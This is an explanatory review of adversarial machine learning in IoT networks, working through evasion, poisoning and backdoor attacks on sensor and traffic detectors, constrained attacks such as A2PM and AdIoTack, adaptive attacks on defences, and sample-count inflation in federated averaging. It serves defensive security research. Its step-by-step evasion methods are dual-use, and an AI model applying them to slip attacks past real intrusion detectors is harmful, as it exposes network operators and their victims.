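# Securing machine learning in Internet of Things networks that handle many types of data

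## How learned models in sensor networks can be attacked

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked devices that sense or act on the physical world, such as thermostats, electricity meters, cameras, fitness bands and pumps. Many have little memory, computing power or energy. They usually send their readings to a gateway, a local computer that collects data from nearby devices and often passes it on to a remote server. A program somewhere along this route uses the readings to make a decision. Engineers used to write the rules of such programs by hand, but increasingly they fit the rules to recorded examples, which produces a learned model. Such models can, for example, distinguish an infected camera's network traffic from ordinary traffic or recognise a fall from the movements of a wristband.

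A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so anyone who controls part of that data can control part of the behaviour without stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the field's terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They point out that designers can often prove a cryptographic scheme secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences are justified by experiments, so a new attack can show that they don't work.

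### The path of a reading

As an example, a small battery-powered device in a storeroom has a thermometer and a gas sensor. The device radios both readings to a gateway, where a model uses them to compute a score. When the score is positive, the gateway sounds an alarm and closes a valve.

An attacker can manipulate what a sensor measures before any computer handles the data. For example, cooling the air around a thermometer lowers its reading. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the sensor accurately reports the cooled air and the rest of the system processes that reading correctly. Much of the early work on physical attacks concerned cameras. Vassilev and colleagues describe how printed spectacle frames misled face recognition and how black and white stickers misled a road-sign classifier. Such attacks have to work under conditions the attacker doesn't control. According to the survey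 *Better Safe Than Never*, doctored images can stop working after a rotation, a rescaling or a change of light. An attacker targeting a thermometer must contend with noise and drift.

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists threats to the device that include fake data, malicious code, the capture of whole nodes, and "sleep deprivation", which drains a battery by keeping the device awake. A captured device is worse than a forged message because it holds the keys, so the gateway receives a false reading with a valid signature. Conventional cryptography provides most of the protection on the radio link, where an attacker can alter, replay or jam messages. A sound authentication scheme exposes altered and replayed messages, provided the device has enough computing power and energy to run it.

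The model receives the sensor reading at the gateway. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes the reading anywhere along the way so that the trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is usually slight, though it need not be, and "slight" is hard to define for sensors. After the model runs, a command goes to the alarm or the valve. An intruder who can forge that command does not need to fool the model, so preventing forgery is a matter for ordinary network security.

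Poisoning attacks take place during training. The attacker corrupts training data or training updates so that the resulting model performs worse or serves the attacker's goals. The simplest version flips labels, marking dangerous readings as safe. In the clean-label version, the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. Sensor networks are vulnerable to poisoning because their operators keep retraining the models. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain on new data because a plant's normal signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal.

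What a poisoning attacker has to corrupt depends on where the model is trained. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023) distinguish three arrangements in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*. In central training, devices upload their data to one server. In federated learning, devices keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. A dishonest device can therefore send a harmful update directly, and the server's best protection is a combining rule that limits the influence of outliers. In the third arrangement, devices exchange updates with each other without a central coordinator.

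A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen. For the storeroom, the trigger might be a gas reading that ends in a particular digit. The model would pass ordinary tests because their data do not contain the trigger. The attacker usually needs access to the training data or code, and later to the live input. Access through the code matters to any firm that outsources training.

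Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on availability and privacy as well as attacks that aim to produce wrong outputs. Energy-latency attacks, which they place under availability, require no knowledge of the model, only the ability to send it inputs. These attacks could be a serious problem for battery-powered devices.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers also classify attacks by how much the adversary knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of it, including the architecture, parameters and training data. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, and may know, for example, how the gateway turns raw packets into model inputs but not the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows nothing about the internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Testers use white-box attacks, even though they may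 look unrealistic, because they show how a system holds up in the worst case.

One of the two main black-box attacks is to query the model repeatedly and use the replies to steer the input towards a wrong answer, which can work even when the replies contain only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but for a storeroom alarm that takes one reading a minute, 1,000 queries would take almost 17 hours, and an attentive operator might notice the odd readings.

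The second route relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example computed on one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to compute an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real target. *Better Safe Than Never* distinguishes transfer between models of the same type trained on different data from transfer between different types of model trained on the same data. Success depends on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the substitute is. The attacker may not need a substitute if a manufacturer ships the same model in every unit, because they can buy one and take it apart.

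### Gradient attacks on a two-sensor alarm

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss J, a number that is large when the output is wrong. A gradient attack turns this around. It keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input, the rate at which the loss changes as that input rises, so its signs tell the attacker which way to push. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. In the form that Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems*, give, it reads:

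x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x), y))

Here x is the original input, f the model, y the correct label and x′ the adversarial example. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to an input in the experiment. FGSM changes every input by the full ε unless its gradient is zero.

One large step can miss when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small ones:

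xₖ₊₁ = Π [ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(f(xₖ), y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point. The projection Π moves any input that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted value, between x − ε and x + ε. (The name says descent although the formula climbs; the attacker descends on an objective of the opposite sign.)

Now let the storeroom detector raise its alarm when

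s = 3t + 2g − 2.6

is positive, where t is the temperature divided by 50 °C and g the gas concentration divided by 1,000 ppm (parts per million). At 40 °C and 400 ppm, t is 0.8 and g is 0.4, so s = 2.4 + 0.8 − 2.6 = 0.6 and the alarm sounds. The correct label is "alarm", the loss grows as s falls, and both weights are positive. FGSM therefore lowers both inputs. With a budget of 0.13 the score drops by 3 × 0.13 + 2 × 0.13 = 0.65, to −0.05, and the alarm goes silent. In physical units the attacker has taken 6.5 °C off the temperature and 130 ppm off the gas reading. PGD would end at the same point, because the gradient of a straight-line score is the same everywhere. Neural networks bend, and there the extra steps pay.

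The falsified readings, 33.5 °C and 270 ppm, are both plausible for a storeroom. The attack works because two modest errors add up in the score. An attacker who controls only the gas sensor must lower its reading by more than 300 ppm, from 400 ppm to below 100 ppm, to bring the score below zero. An attacker who controls only the thermometer must change its reading by a little over 10 °C. Which sensors an attacker can reach may therefore matter more than how sophisticated the algorithm is.

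Gradient attacks show what is possible, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which use images to imitate trusted websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

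### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This is adversarial training, and its objective has two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the change δ that increases the loss most without moving any single input by more than ε. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the training data. In practice, the inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so the defender runs PGD or a similar method on each batch, updates the parameters, and repeats. Training therefore takes considerably more computation.

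For the storeroom detector, the inner problem is easy because the worst attack always lowers the score by five times the budget. Suppose the defender keeps the weights and wants every reading that now raises the alarm to still raise it after an attack with a budget of 0.13. The alarm must then sound whenever s exceeds −0.65, which means whenever 3t + 2g exceeds 1.95. This stops the attack above, but a warm, harmless day at 30 °C and 100 ppm gives 3t + 2g = 2.0 and now sets off the alarm too. Full adversarial training would also adjust the weights and might cause fewer false alarms for the same protection, but it faces the same kind of trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues report that it usually reduces accuracy on clean data, and they regard the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

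The protection also holds only for changes within the budget ε. An attacker who has captured the thermometer can exceed the limit of 0.13. If the device reports 19 °C instead of 40 °C, the sum falls to 1.94 and even the stricter detector raises no alarm. The experimenter assumes the value of ε, and someone has to justify it for each type of sensor.

Vassilev and colleagues name two other families of defence that have remained effective. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer, which gives a guarantee against changes up to a certain size. Formal verification proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the output, but it requires so much computation that it has not scaled well.

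### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Most of the defences that researchers have proposed fared worse than these three, and an example shows how they failed. Suppose the storeroom's engineer has the gateway round temperatures to the nearest 10 °C and gas readings to the nearest 100 ppm, hoping to erase small manipulations. A tester then runs FGSM against the new detector. Because rounding removes the effect of a tiny change in temperature, the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the reading unchanged, the alarm sounds, and the tester wrongly concludes that the defence is perfect.

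An attacker who knows about the rounding can lower the readings by 5.1 °C and 51 ppm, to 34.9 °C and 349 ppm. These round to 30 and 300, so the score becomes 1.8 + 0.6 − 2.6 = −0.2 and the alarm does not sound. Without the rounding, an attacker who shifted both inputs by the same scaled amount had to change them by more than 6 °C and 120 ppm. The rounding, intended as a defence, therefore made the detector easier to fool, although the test indicated the opposite.

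This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. (*A Holistic Review* uses the term differently, for an attack that adjusts its inputs in response to the model's outputs.) Defences that hide the gradient, as the rounding does, were once common for image classifiers. Researchers broke several of them by replacing the step that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation whenever they computed the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues also report that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another team circumvented 13 defences with attacks tailored to each. Testing a defence only against standard attacks therefore shows very little, and testers also need to try the attacks that an informed opponent would design.

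### What sets sensor networks apart

Researchers developed much of this theory by studying image classifiers on powerful computers. Sensor networks differ in several ways, most of which help the attacker.

The devices stand unattended in fields, stairwells and other people's homes, where an attacker can handle them without hurry. They also belong to many parties. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart metering system in which household sensors send consumption data through gateways to cloud services for forecasting and billing. The resident, the utility and the cloud operator may be separate parties, and perhaps none of them can inspect the whole chain.

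Devices also differ in size, and *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) groups them into classes by memory. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet and recorded its approval for publication in a *Document Action*. One KiB is 1,024 bytes, one MiB is 1,024 KiB, and one GiB is 1,024 MiB.

| Class | Working memory | Program storage | Example |
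|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB | ATtiny chip |
| 1 | about 10 KiB | about 100 KiB | STM32F103CB chip |
| 2 | about 50 KiB | about 250 KiB | STM32F103RC chip |
| 3 | about 100 KiB | 500 to 1,000 KiB | STM32F103RG chip |
| 4 | 300 to 1,000 KiB | 1,000 to 2,000 KiB | STM32F745 chip |
| 10 | mostly 32 to 128 MiB | 4 to 16 MiB | router with OpenWRT software |
| 15 | 0.5 to 1 GiB | ample | Raspberry Pi |

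A small neural network with 100,000 parameters of one byte each would fill almost the entire program storage of a class 1 device, leaving no room for the program. Class 0 devices most likely cannot communicate securely with the internet on their own, and Bormann expects them to rely on gateways or other larger machines. These limits are one reason why the model often runs on the gateway, and why the gateway has to accept many readings without verifying them. The limits may persist, because chip makers in this market tend to use technical progress to reduce prices and power consumption before they use it to increase computing power. Energy is also limited, since some devices run on a single battery that nobody can replace, and every extra calculation for a defence shortens their life.

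Updates are slow for related reasons. Bormann has a category for devices whose software cannot be upgraded, marked "discard for upgrade". Other devices go out of service while the new software loads. The link may also slow updates. Sending the 100,000-byte network above takes more than 13 minutes of continuous transmission at 1,000 bits per second, and about 22 hours at 10 bits per second. The owner of ten thousand buried soil sensors may therefore have to keep using the old model after researchers publish a new attack, whereas the owner of a web service can retrain and replace the model centrally.

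The last difference is that a "small change" means something different for each modality, a type of data with its own structure and units, such as traffic records, motion series, radio samples or sound. For images, researchers usually ask whether a person would notice the change, but nobody looks at a thermometer's data stream in that way. Researchers also measure size with several norms, and the choice of norm affects which change counts as smallest. FGSM and PGD, as written above, limit the largest change to any single input (the L∞ norm). *Better Safe Than Never* assigns FGSM to the L1 norm, the sum of all changes, but this does not match the formula. For the storeroom alarm, the smallest change an attacker needs is about 6 °C and 120 ppm under L∞, about 6.9 °C and 92 ppm under L2 (straight-line distance), and a little over 10 °C, all on the thermometer, under L1.

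Input scaling matters just as much. If the engineer had divided temperatures by 100 °C and doubled the weight, the detector would behave the same in every room, but the budget ε needed to silence it would fall from 0.12 to 0.075. Two experiments with the same ε are comparable only if they scale their inputs the same way.

Some types of data cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A packet count, for example, must be a whole number. Values can also limit one another, since a connection cannot carry more data packets than total packets. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which attacks designed for images produced records that no real traffic could generate. An attacker must therefore find a change that fools the model but still describes traffic a machine can send.

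## Network traffic and the detection of infected devices

An infected camera or light bulb usually keeps working, so its owner notices nothing. But its traffic changes as the malware contacts a server for instructions, probes other addresses for open ports, or joins many other infected devices in flooding a website with requests. A machine learning detector on the gateway can look for this traffic without software on the device, which suits devices that have no room for security software.

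### From packets to flow records

Detectors of infected devices usually work from packet headers, because encryption often hides the packets' contents. The headers give each packet's addresses, ports, protocol and size. Software groups the packets that pass between two endpoints into a flow and summarises the flow in one record, which lists its duration, its packet and byte counts, the time between packets, and how the connection opened and closed. Each record is a row in a table whose columns are features, and a classifier gives the row a label such as "benign" or "port scan".

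Some features are categories, such as the protocol. Engineers turn these into numbers with one-hot encoding, which creates a column for every possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. For example, a TCP flow has a 1 in the TCP column and a 0 in the ICMP column.

The classifier is often a random forest, which is a set of decision trees trained on different parts of the data. Each tree tests a record against a series of thresholds, such as whether it has more than 100 packets, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a label. The forest outputs the most common label among its trees. A small change to a record can change a tree's output only if it crosses a threshold, so a tree has no useful gradient, and FGSM and PGD don't work on it directly.

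Several of the studies below use IoT-23, a public dataset from the Stratosphere Research Laboratory of 23 labelled network traffic captures, made in 2018 and 2019 while malware attacked real IoT devices. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) merges two of the captures into a set of 1,031,893 flows. Of these, 539,587 are port scans and 471,198 are benign. Another 14,394 belong to distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines overload one target, and 6,714 passed between malware and the server that controls it. The researchers discarded addresses and timestamps. After encoding, 42 columns remained, 8 numerical and 34 categorical.

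Researchers often split traffic flows at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, so both sets come from the same infections. Most models score above 99% on such a test, but they may perform much worse on malware that was not in the training data.

### Which fields an attacker can change

An attacker outside the gateway can only send packets and cannot directly edit the record that the gateway computes from them, so an altered record has to describe possible traffic. Vitorino and colleagues distinguish domain constraints, which follow from how networks work, from class-specific constraints, which follow from what a particular attack has to achieve.

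*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) uses a short denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with rapid requests, to illustrate two ways that altering traffic data can fail to produce a real attack. Raising the shortest gap between packets may lead a model to call the flow benign. If the shortest gap now exceeds the longest one, the flow cannot exist. Otherwise the flow can exist, but the requests may arrive too slowly to overload the server, in which case the model is right to call the flow benign.

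Packet sizes also limit which traffic records are possible. In *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) give the example of a record with more than nine incoming DNS packets (DNS translates names into internet addresses) and at most 100 bytes in total. Such a record is impossible because an Ethernet frame has at least 64 bytes, so ten frames have at least 640. An attacker can add packets to a device's total for the current minute but cannot take back those the device has already sent.

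Attacks designed for images do not account for these rules. Vitorino and colleagues tried two of them on a flow from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the few inputs with the most influence, gave the flow two destination ports. It also set a flag that ends the connection, which defeats the purpose of Slowloris. The one-pixel attack, which changes a single input, set a flag that resets the connection.

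### Random changes within observed limits

Vitorino and colleagues developed the adaptative perturbation pattern method (A2PM), which learns the limits on its perturbations from real traffic. In their tests, it is a grey-box attack that uses the list of features and the model's predicted labels but not its parameters or gradients, so it works on random forests as well as neural networks.

A2PM treats each class of attack separately. For every numerical feature it notes the lowest value m and the highest value M that occur in that class. It then changes the feature by

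P = (M − m) · ε

where ε is a random number, normally between 0.1 and 0.3. (Here ε is a share of the observed range, drawn afresh each time, and not a fixed budget.) The method adds or subtracts P at random and cuts the result off at m or M. If the flows of a class last between 10 and 110 seconds and ε is 0.2, a flow of 40 seconds becomes one of 20 or 60 seconds. Counts change only by whole numbers.

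Categorical features depend on one another, so A2PM handles them differently. It lists the combinations of values that occur together in the class and swaps a flow's combination for another on the list. The user can lock some features. In the IoT test, the port, protocol and application service stayed fixed so that the altered flow still fitted its type of attack. A2PM then passes the altered flows to the model and repeats the procedure until further rounds produce no new errors, up to a maximum of 50 rounds.

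A2PM produces realistic combinations of categorical features. In one DDoS flow from IoT-23, it replaced the connection state and history with another pair found in real DDoS flows, whereas JSMA assigned the flow to TCP and ICMP at the same time.

The numerical features are less convincing. The original Slowloris flow lasts about 109 seconds, with 0.0825 packets a second and an average gap of 13.6 seconds, all of which fit a flow of nine packets. A2PM's version lasts 119 seconds, but its rate of 0.0429 packets a second implies about five packets, while its average gap of 19.4 seconds implies about seven, and no real flow has both. Vitorino and colleagues regard this example as valid traffic, but the configuration they used only keeps each number within its own range and doesn't make duration, rate and gap consistent with each other.

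The attack method A2PM was tested against a random forest and a small neural network on IoT traffic from the IoT-23 dataset and enterprise traffic from CIC-IDS2017, which was recorded on a network with 25 users. Accuracy was measured only on malicious flows, because A2PM does not alter benign flows and including them would have raised the score. On the enterprise data, both models started above 99%. A single round of attacks designed to get malicious flows classified as benign lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 15% and the random forest's by about 33%. After 50 rounds, both models had little accuracy left.

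On IoT-23 the decline was much slower. The neural network fell below 50% only in round 43, and the forest settled at about 86%. The researchers suggest that tree-based models may be inherently more robust on IoT traffic. It seems at least as likely that the decline was slower because the attacker could alter less of the data. A2PM could change only 8 numerical features in IoT-23, compared with 58 in the enterprise data, and it also had one more locked category in IoT-23.

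For adversarial training, the researchers added one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data. On the enterprise data, the forest then kept its original 99.91% throughout the attack. On IoT-23, adversarial training brought no considerable improvement when the attacker sought any wrong label, including the name of a different attack, and the forest had begun to level off by the fifth round even without it. When the attacker sought the label "benign", the training raised the forest from about 86% to above 99%, although many flows still got past the neural network. An operator will usually care more about this second kind of attack, since a port scan mislabelled as a flood still raises an alarm.

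Adversarial training helped more clearly in the follow-up study. Vitorino and colleagues tested four tree-based models on IoT-23 and on Bot-IoT, a dataset from a testbed at the University of New South Wales, with up to 30 attempts per flow. The models were a random forest; XGBoost and LightGBM, which build each new tree to correct the errors of earlier ones; and an isolation forest, which looks for outliers without using labels. When the models only had to separate malicious from benign flows, XGBoost had the lowest score under attack on IoT-23, at 68.35%, and LightGBM dropped to 26.04% on Bot-IoT. After adversarial training, every model except the isolation forest scored above 97% on Bot-IoT. When the models also had to name the type of attack, the random forest kept a score of 99.98% on Bot-IoT.

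The test behind these figures favoured the defended models. A2PM generated both the training examples and the attacks, though from separate flows, so the models faced only the kind of change they had trained on. No attack took the defence into account. The accuracy scores also exclude benign flows, so a model that labelled everything malicious would score 100% in the two-class test. Even if the scores had included benign flows, Bot-IoT would hardly have revealed this fault, because the selection contains only 477 benign flows among 668,522.

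### Searching the trees themselves

A2PM makes random changes and checks the resulting labels. Pashamokhtari and colleagues instead assume an attacker with full access to the forest, including its thresholds. Their system, AdIoTack, is meant to help security teams test their own detectors.

The detector in this study learns only from benign traffic. Every minute, it counts the packets and bytes in eight kinds of traffic for each device, such as incoming DNS or outgoing internet traffic, and guesses the device's type from these 16 numbers. The score is the share of decision trees that vote for the winning type. If the score falls more than one standard deviation below its average in training, the detector raises an alarm. For an Amazon Echo speaker, the average was 0.94 and the standard deviation was 0.10, so a score below 0.84 raised an alarm.

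AdIoTack tries to hide volumetric attacks, which work by sending large amounts of traffic. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a device many requests that give the victim's address as the sender, so the device's replies go to the victim. IoT devices normally send so little traffic that these replies stand out. AdIoTack looks for conditions under which traffic containing the full attack still passes as normal.

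Suppose the attack needs a feature f₁ to exceed 1,000. AdIoTack searches the first tree for a path to a leaf with the right device type and finds one that requires f₁ above 100 and f₂ above 50. Both conditions are compatible with the attack, so it keeps them. In the second tree, the first suitable path requires f₁ to be at most 50, which conflicts with the attack, so AdIoTack takes another path that requires f₃ above 10 and f₂ at most 60. The conditions are now f₁ above 1,000, f₂ between 50 and 60, and f₃ above 10. AdIoTack continues through the remaining trees, skipping any that offer no compatible path and checking that the packet sizes are possible. Finally, it submits a sample record to the forest to see whether enough trees vote for the device. The order of the trees affects the outcome, so it repeats the search in several orders.

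In effect, the attacker pads the attack with irrelevant traffic. The padding amounted to 2% of the attack packets for TCP SYN reflection and 14% for reflection using SSDP, a protocol that devices use to find each other.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues trained their models on traffic from nine consumer devices, recorded between February and May 2020. Using AdIoTack, they found fewer weaknesses in the random forest than in two other tree ensembles, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, so they used the forest from then on. They then ran a 35-minute attack test on the live network, beginning with a quiet period. On the three devices whose results they show, every disguised attack went undetected except during one minute on a Chromecast, while undisguised attacks of the same size scored below the threshold. Disguised attacks were impossible on three of the nine devices. A Samsung camera's normal traffic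 already exceeded a limit that the disguise required, and technical details of the network prevented such attacks on an Amazon Echo and a Philips Hue bulb.

Timing also mattered, because the attacker has to complete the padding before the detector takes its count. For a motion sensor, the success rate fell to 23% when the attacker's one-minute window was 30 seconds out of step with the detector's, but for the Chromecast the offset made almost no difference.

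A decision tree trained on benign traffic contains only the tests needed to tell devices apart. Many leaves therefore have no upper limit on some features, and any quantity of traffic can reach them. The researchers fixed this by adding the missing limits after training, setting each to the highest value that the device had reached in the training data. An Amazon Echo, for example, never sent more than four DNS packets a minute. Records above the limit go to a new leaf that marks them as malicious. This requires no retraining and no examples of attacks.

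Adding upper limits to features for which a path had only lower limits caught all the SSDP attacks and 86% of the large SYN attacks. With a further limit on outgoing internet packets at every leaf, the forest caught 63% of SYN attacks with fewer than 200 packets a minute, 75% of those with between 200 and 700, and all of the larger ones. The researchers also reran AdIoTack's search on the patched forest, an adaptive test that most of the studies here lack, and it found no way for attacks above 600 packets to evade detection. The search never backtracks, so its failure alone is weak evidence that evasion is impossible. But the limit on outgoing internet packets holds regardless of the search, because no tree can vote for a device whose count exceeds it.

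Smaller attacks can still get through because they stay within the device's normal range. Those that did averaged 117 packets a minute. That is negligible from one device, but 10,000 devices at that rate would send a victim almost 20,000 packets a second. The method also depends on devices having modest, repetitive traffic, so it would work poorly for a laptop.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues give the forest's false-positive rate as 9% in one place and 0.09% in another, where they report that adding the first set of limits left it unchanged. With one verdict per device per minute, 9% means about 130 false alarms per device each day, and 0.09% means about one. Readers can't judge the detector's practical value without knowing which rate is correct.

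### Why two tests can rank the same models differently

Many studies still apply attacks designed for images to traffic records without constraints. Jamiri and Zyane (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in IoT*, ran FGSM and PGD on models trained on IoT-23. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and used a perturbation budget of 0.03.

| Model | Accuracy on clean data | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
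| Convolutional neural network | 69% | 45% | 32% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 60% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 74% | 62% | 55% |
| Naive Bayes | 30% | 22% | 15% |

In Jamiri and Zyane's results, the support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary fitted to the data, does better than decision trees under both attacks, although they conclude that decision trees are the most robust. The models' scores on clean data are also weak. Port scans make up 61% of the records, so a program that labeled every record a port scan would score about 61%, more than any of the models after PGD.

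Tests with and without constraints can produce different rankings of detectors because they allow the attacker to change different things. For example, one detector might rely on port and protocol and another on the number of packets. An attack that may change any column can defeat the first by inventing a port that is half one value and half another. A real attacker cannot do this but can easily send more packets, so in practice the second detector would fail first.

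A2PM also permits larger changes. It moves a numerical feature by 10% to 30% of its range, while Jamiri and Zyane allowed only 3%, so a constrained attack is not necessarily milder.

The method of attack influences the result just as much. Jamiri and Zyane do not explain how they ran gradient attacks on a decision tree, which has no gradient. One common way is to compute adversarial examples on a neural network and hope that they also fool the tree. A good score for the tree may then only show that the examples transferred badly. Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, studied transfer between convolutional networks on three datasets, one of which included traffic from nine IoT devices infected with the malware Mirai or BASHLITE. Most adversarial examples did not transfer, even between these fairly similar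 models. In the cases where they did, mainly between two architectures trained on the same data, 63% to 100% of the examples succeeded.

A random forest withstood A2PM's random changes fairly well on IoT-23, but a forest in AdIoTack's tests failed against a search that used the forest's thresholds. The two studies used different data and types of detector, so they do not isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge, but they show that a forest's score against one kind of attacker is a poor guide to its score against another.

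### Choosing a defence for each record

If different attacks call for different defences, a gateway could hold several and pick one for each record. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *SAGE*. They trained ten defences, including several forms of adversarial training, and attacked the traffic data with nine methods at four strengths. They noted which defence did best on each altered record, then trained a second model to predict the best defence from the record itself. To limit the work, they trained this model on a subset of the records, chosen for being uncertain and varied.

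The results below are macro-F1 scores averaged over the nine attacks. Macro-F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and gives every class equal weight. The last column shows the score that a perfect choice for every record would have achieved.

| Dataset | Best single defence | SAGE | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.23% | 85.03% | 93.40% |
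| WUSTL-IIoT | 59.49% | 61.43% | 83.33% |
| X-IIoTID | 80.25% | 84.85% | 95.85% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 79.65% | 82.61% | 86.45% |

SAGE beats the best single defence on all four datasets, by between 2 and 9 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 201%, but that figure is the mean of the relative gains against nine attacks on one dataset, WUSTL-IIoT. Nearly all of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, where the score rose from 2.13% to 40.47%. Without DeepFool the mean gain is about 1%, and SAGE did worse than the single defence against five of the nine attacks. The 3.8% gap to the perfect choice that the paper highlights is also the smallest of the four datasets, and on WUSTL-IIoT the gap is almost 22 points.

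SAGE also depends on being trained on the attack it faces. When Chen and colleagues left DeepFool out of the training, the score against it on WUSTL-IIoT fell from 36.24% to 0.99%. Only one of the nine attacks, CaFA, is designed to respect the constraints of tabular data, and leaving it out lowered the score against it on Edge-IIoTset from 70.51% to 31.13%. The researchers generated all the altered records before they trained the selector, so they did not test attacks designed to steer it towards a weak defence, which an informed attacker would surely try. Selection takes about a millisecond per record, but the researchers measured this on a server with a powerful graphics processor.

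### Poisoning detectors that never stop learning

The studies described so far test attacks on finished models. Some detectors update themselves with every new record, so an attacker can keep poisoning them for as long as they run. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five such online learners, all tree-based, on the IoTID20 dataset. They either flipped the labels of training records or added noise of up to 10% of each feature's range, and compared ordinary training with a form of adversarial training.

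The table gives the F1 scores for label flipping, with no records poisoned and with all of them poisoned.

| Learner | Ordinary, none poisoned | Adversarial, none poisoned | Ordinary, all poisoned | Adversarial, all poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.911 | 0.550 | 0.006 | 0.661 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.911 | 0.124 | 0.049 | 0.904 |
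| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.778 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.914 | 0.133 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight Streaming Random Patches' score of 0.904 as the most robust result. But about 94% of the test records seem to belong to one class, and a program that always predicted that class would score 0.914. Three of the five learners score exactly 0.914 without any poisoning, so they may never have learned to tell the classes apart.

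The adversarial training is also unusual because the added examples would normally carry their correct labels. The researchers instead created them with the same procedure as the attack, after any poisoning had taken place. For label flipping, this apparently means adding records with flipped labels. That would explain why the defence lowered the score of Streaming Random Patches from 0.911 to 0.124 without an attack. It may also explain the recovery under full poisoning. The scores suggest that there are only two classes, so flipping a label that the attacker has already flipped would restore the correct one. If so, the result is of little use to operators, who do not know which labels are false.

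Noise lowered scores less, and sometimes not at all. With 40% of the records altered, the undefended Adaptive Random Forest scored 0.980, better than with clean data. With all records altered, Leveraging Bagging scored 0.933 with adversarial training and 0.937 without it. The study used one dataset and did not repeat its runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether drift detectors could detect the poisoning. These programs track a model's errors and raise an alarm when the pattern changes, which usually means the traffic has changed. In the label-flipping tests, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned record. In the noise test with the most alarms, one of the 24 alarms did.

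## Poisoned updates in federated learning

A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like needs many examples, and a smart plug or door sensor sends little traffic. Pooling traffic recordings from many households would help, but those recordings reveal when people are at home and what they do there. Federated learning leaves the recordings on each household's gateway, but the server then has to combine the gateways' model updates without seeing the data behind them.

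### One round of federated averaging

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) built DÏoT, which they believe was the first intrusion detector trained with federated learning. A gateway in each home serves as the Wi-Fi router and monitors the devices, while a central service maintains one model for each type of device.

A training round for a smart plug begins when the service sends the current model to every gateway that has such a plug. Gateway i trains this model further on its own recordings, which gives it new parameters Wᵢ. It returns these along with the number of samples sᵢ that it used. The service then computes the new shared model G as a weighted average:

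G = Σ (sᵢ / s) · Wᵢ, where s = Σ sᵢ

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client by the number of samples it reports. Suppose one gateway trained on 3,000 samples and set a parameter to 0.20, and another trained on 1,000 samples and set it to 0.40. The new value is 0.25. However, the service cannot check the sample counts. If the second gateway claims 97,000 samples, the new value is 0.394, close to the 0.40 it sent. Many researchers therefore give all clients equal weight.

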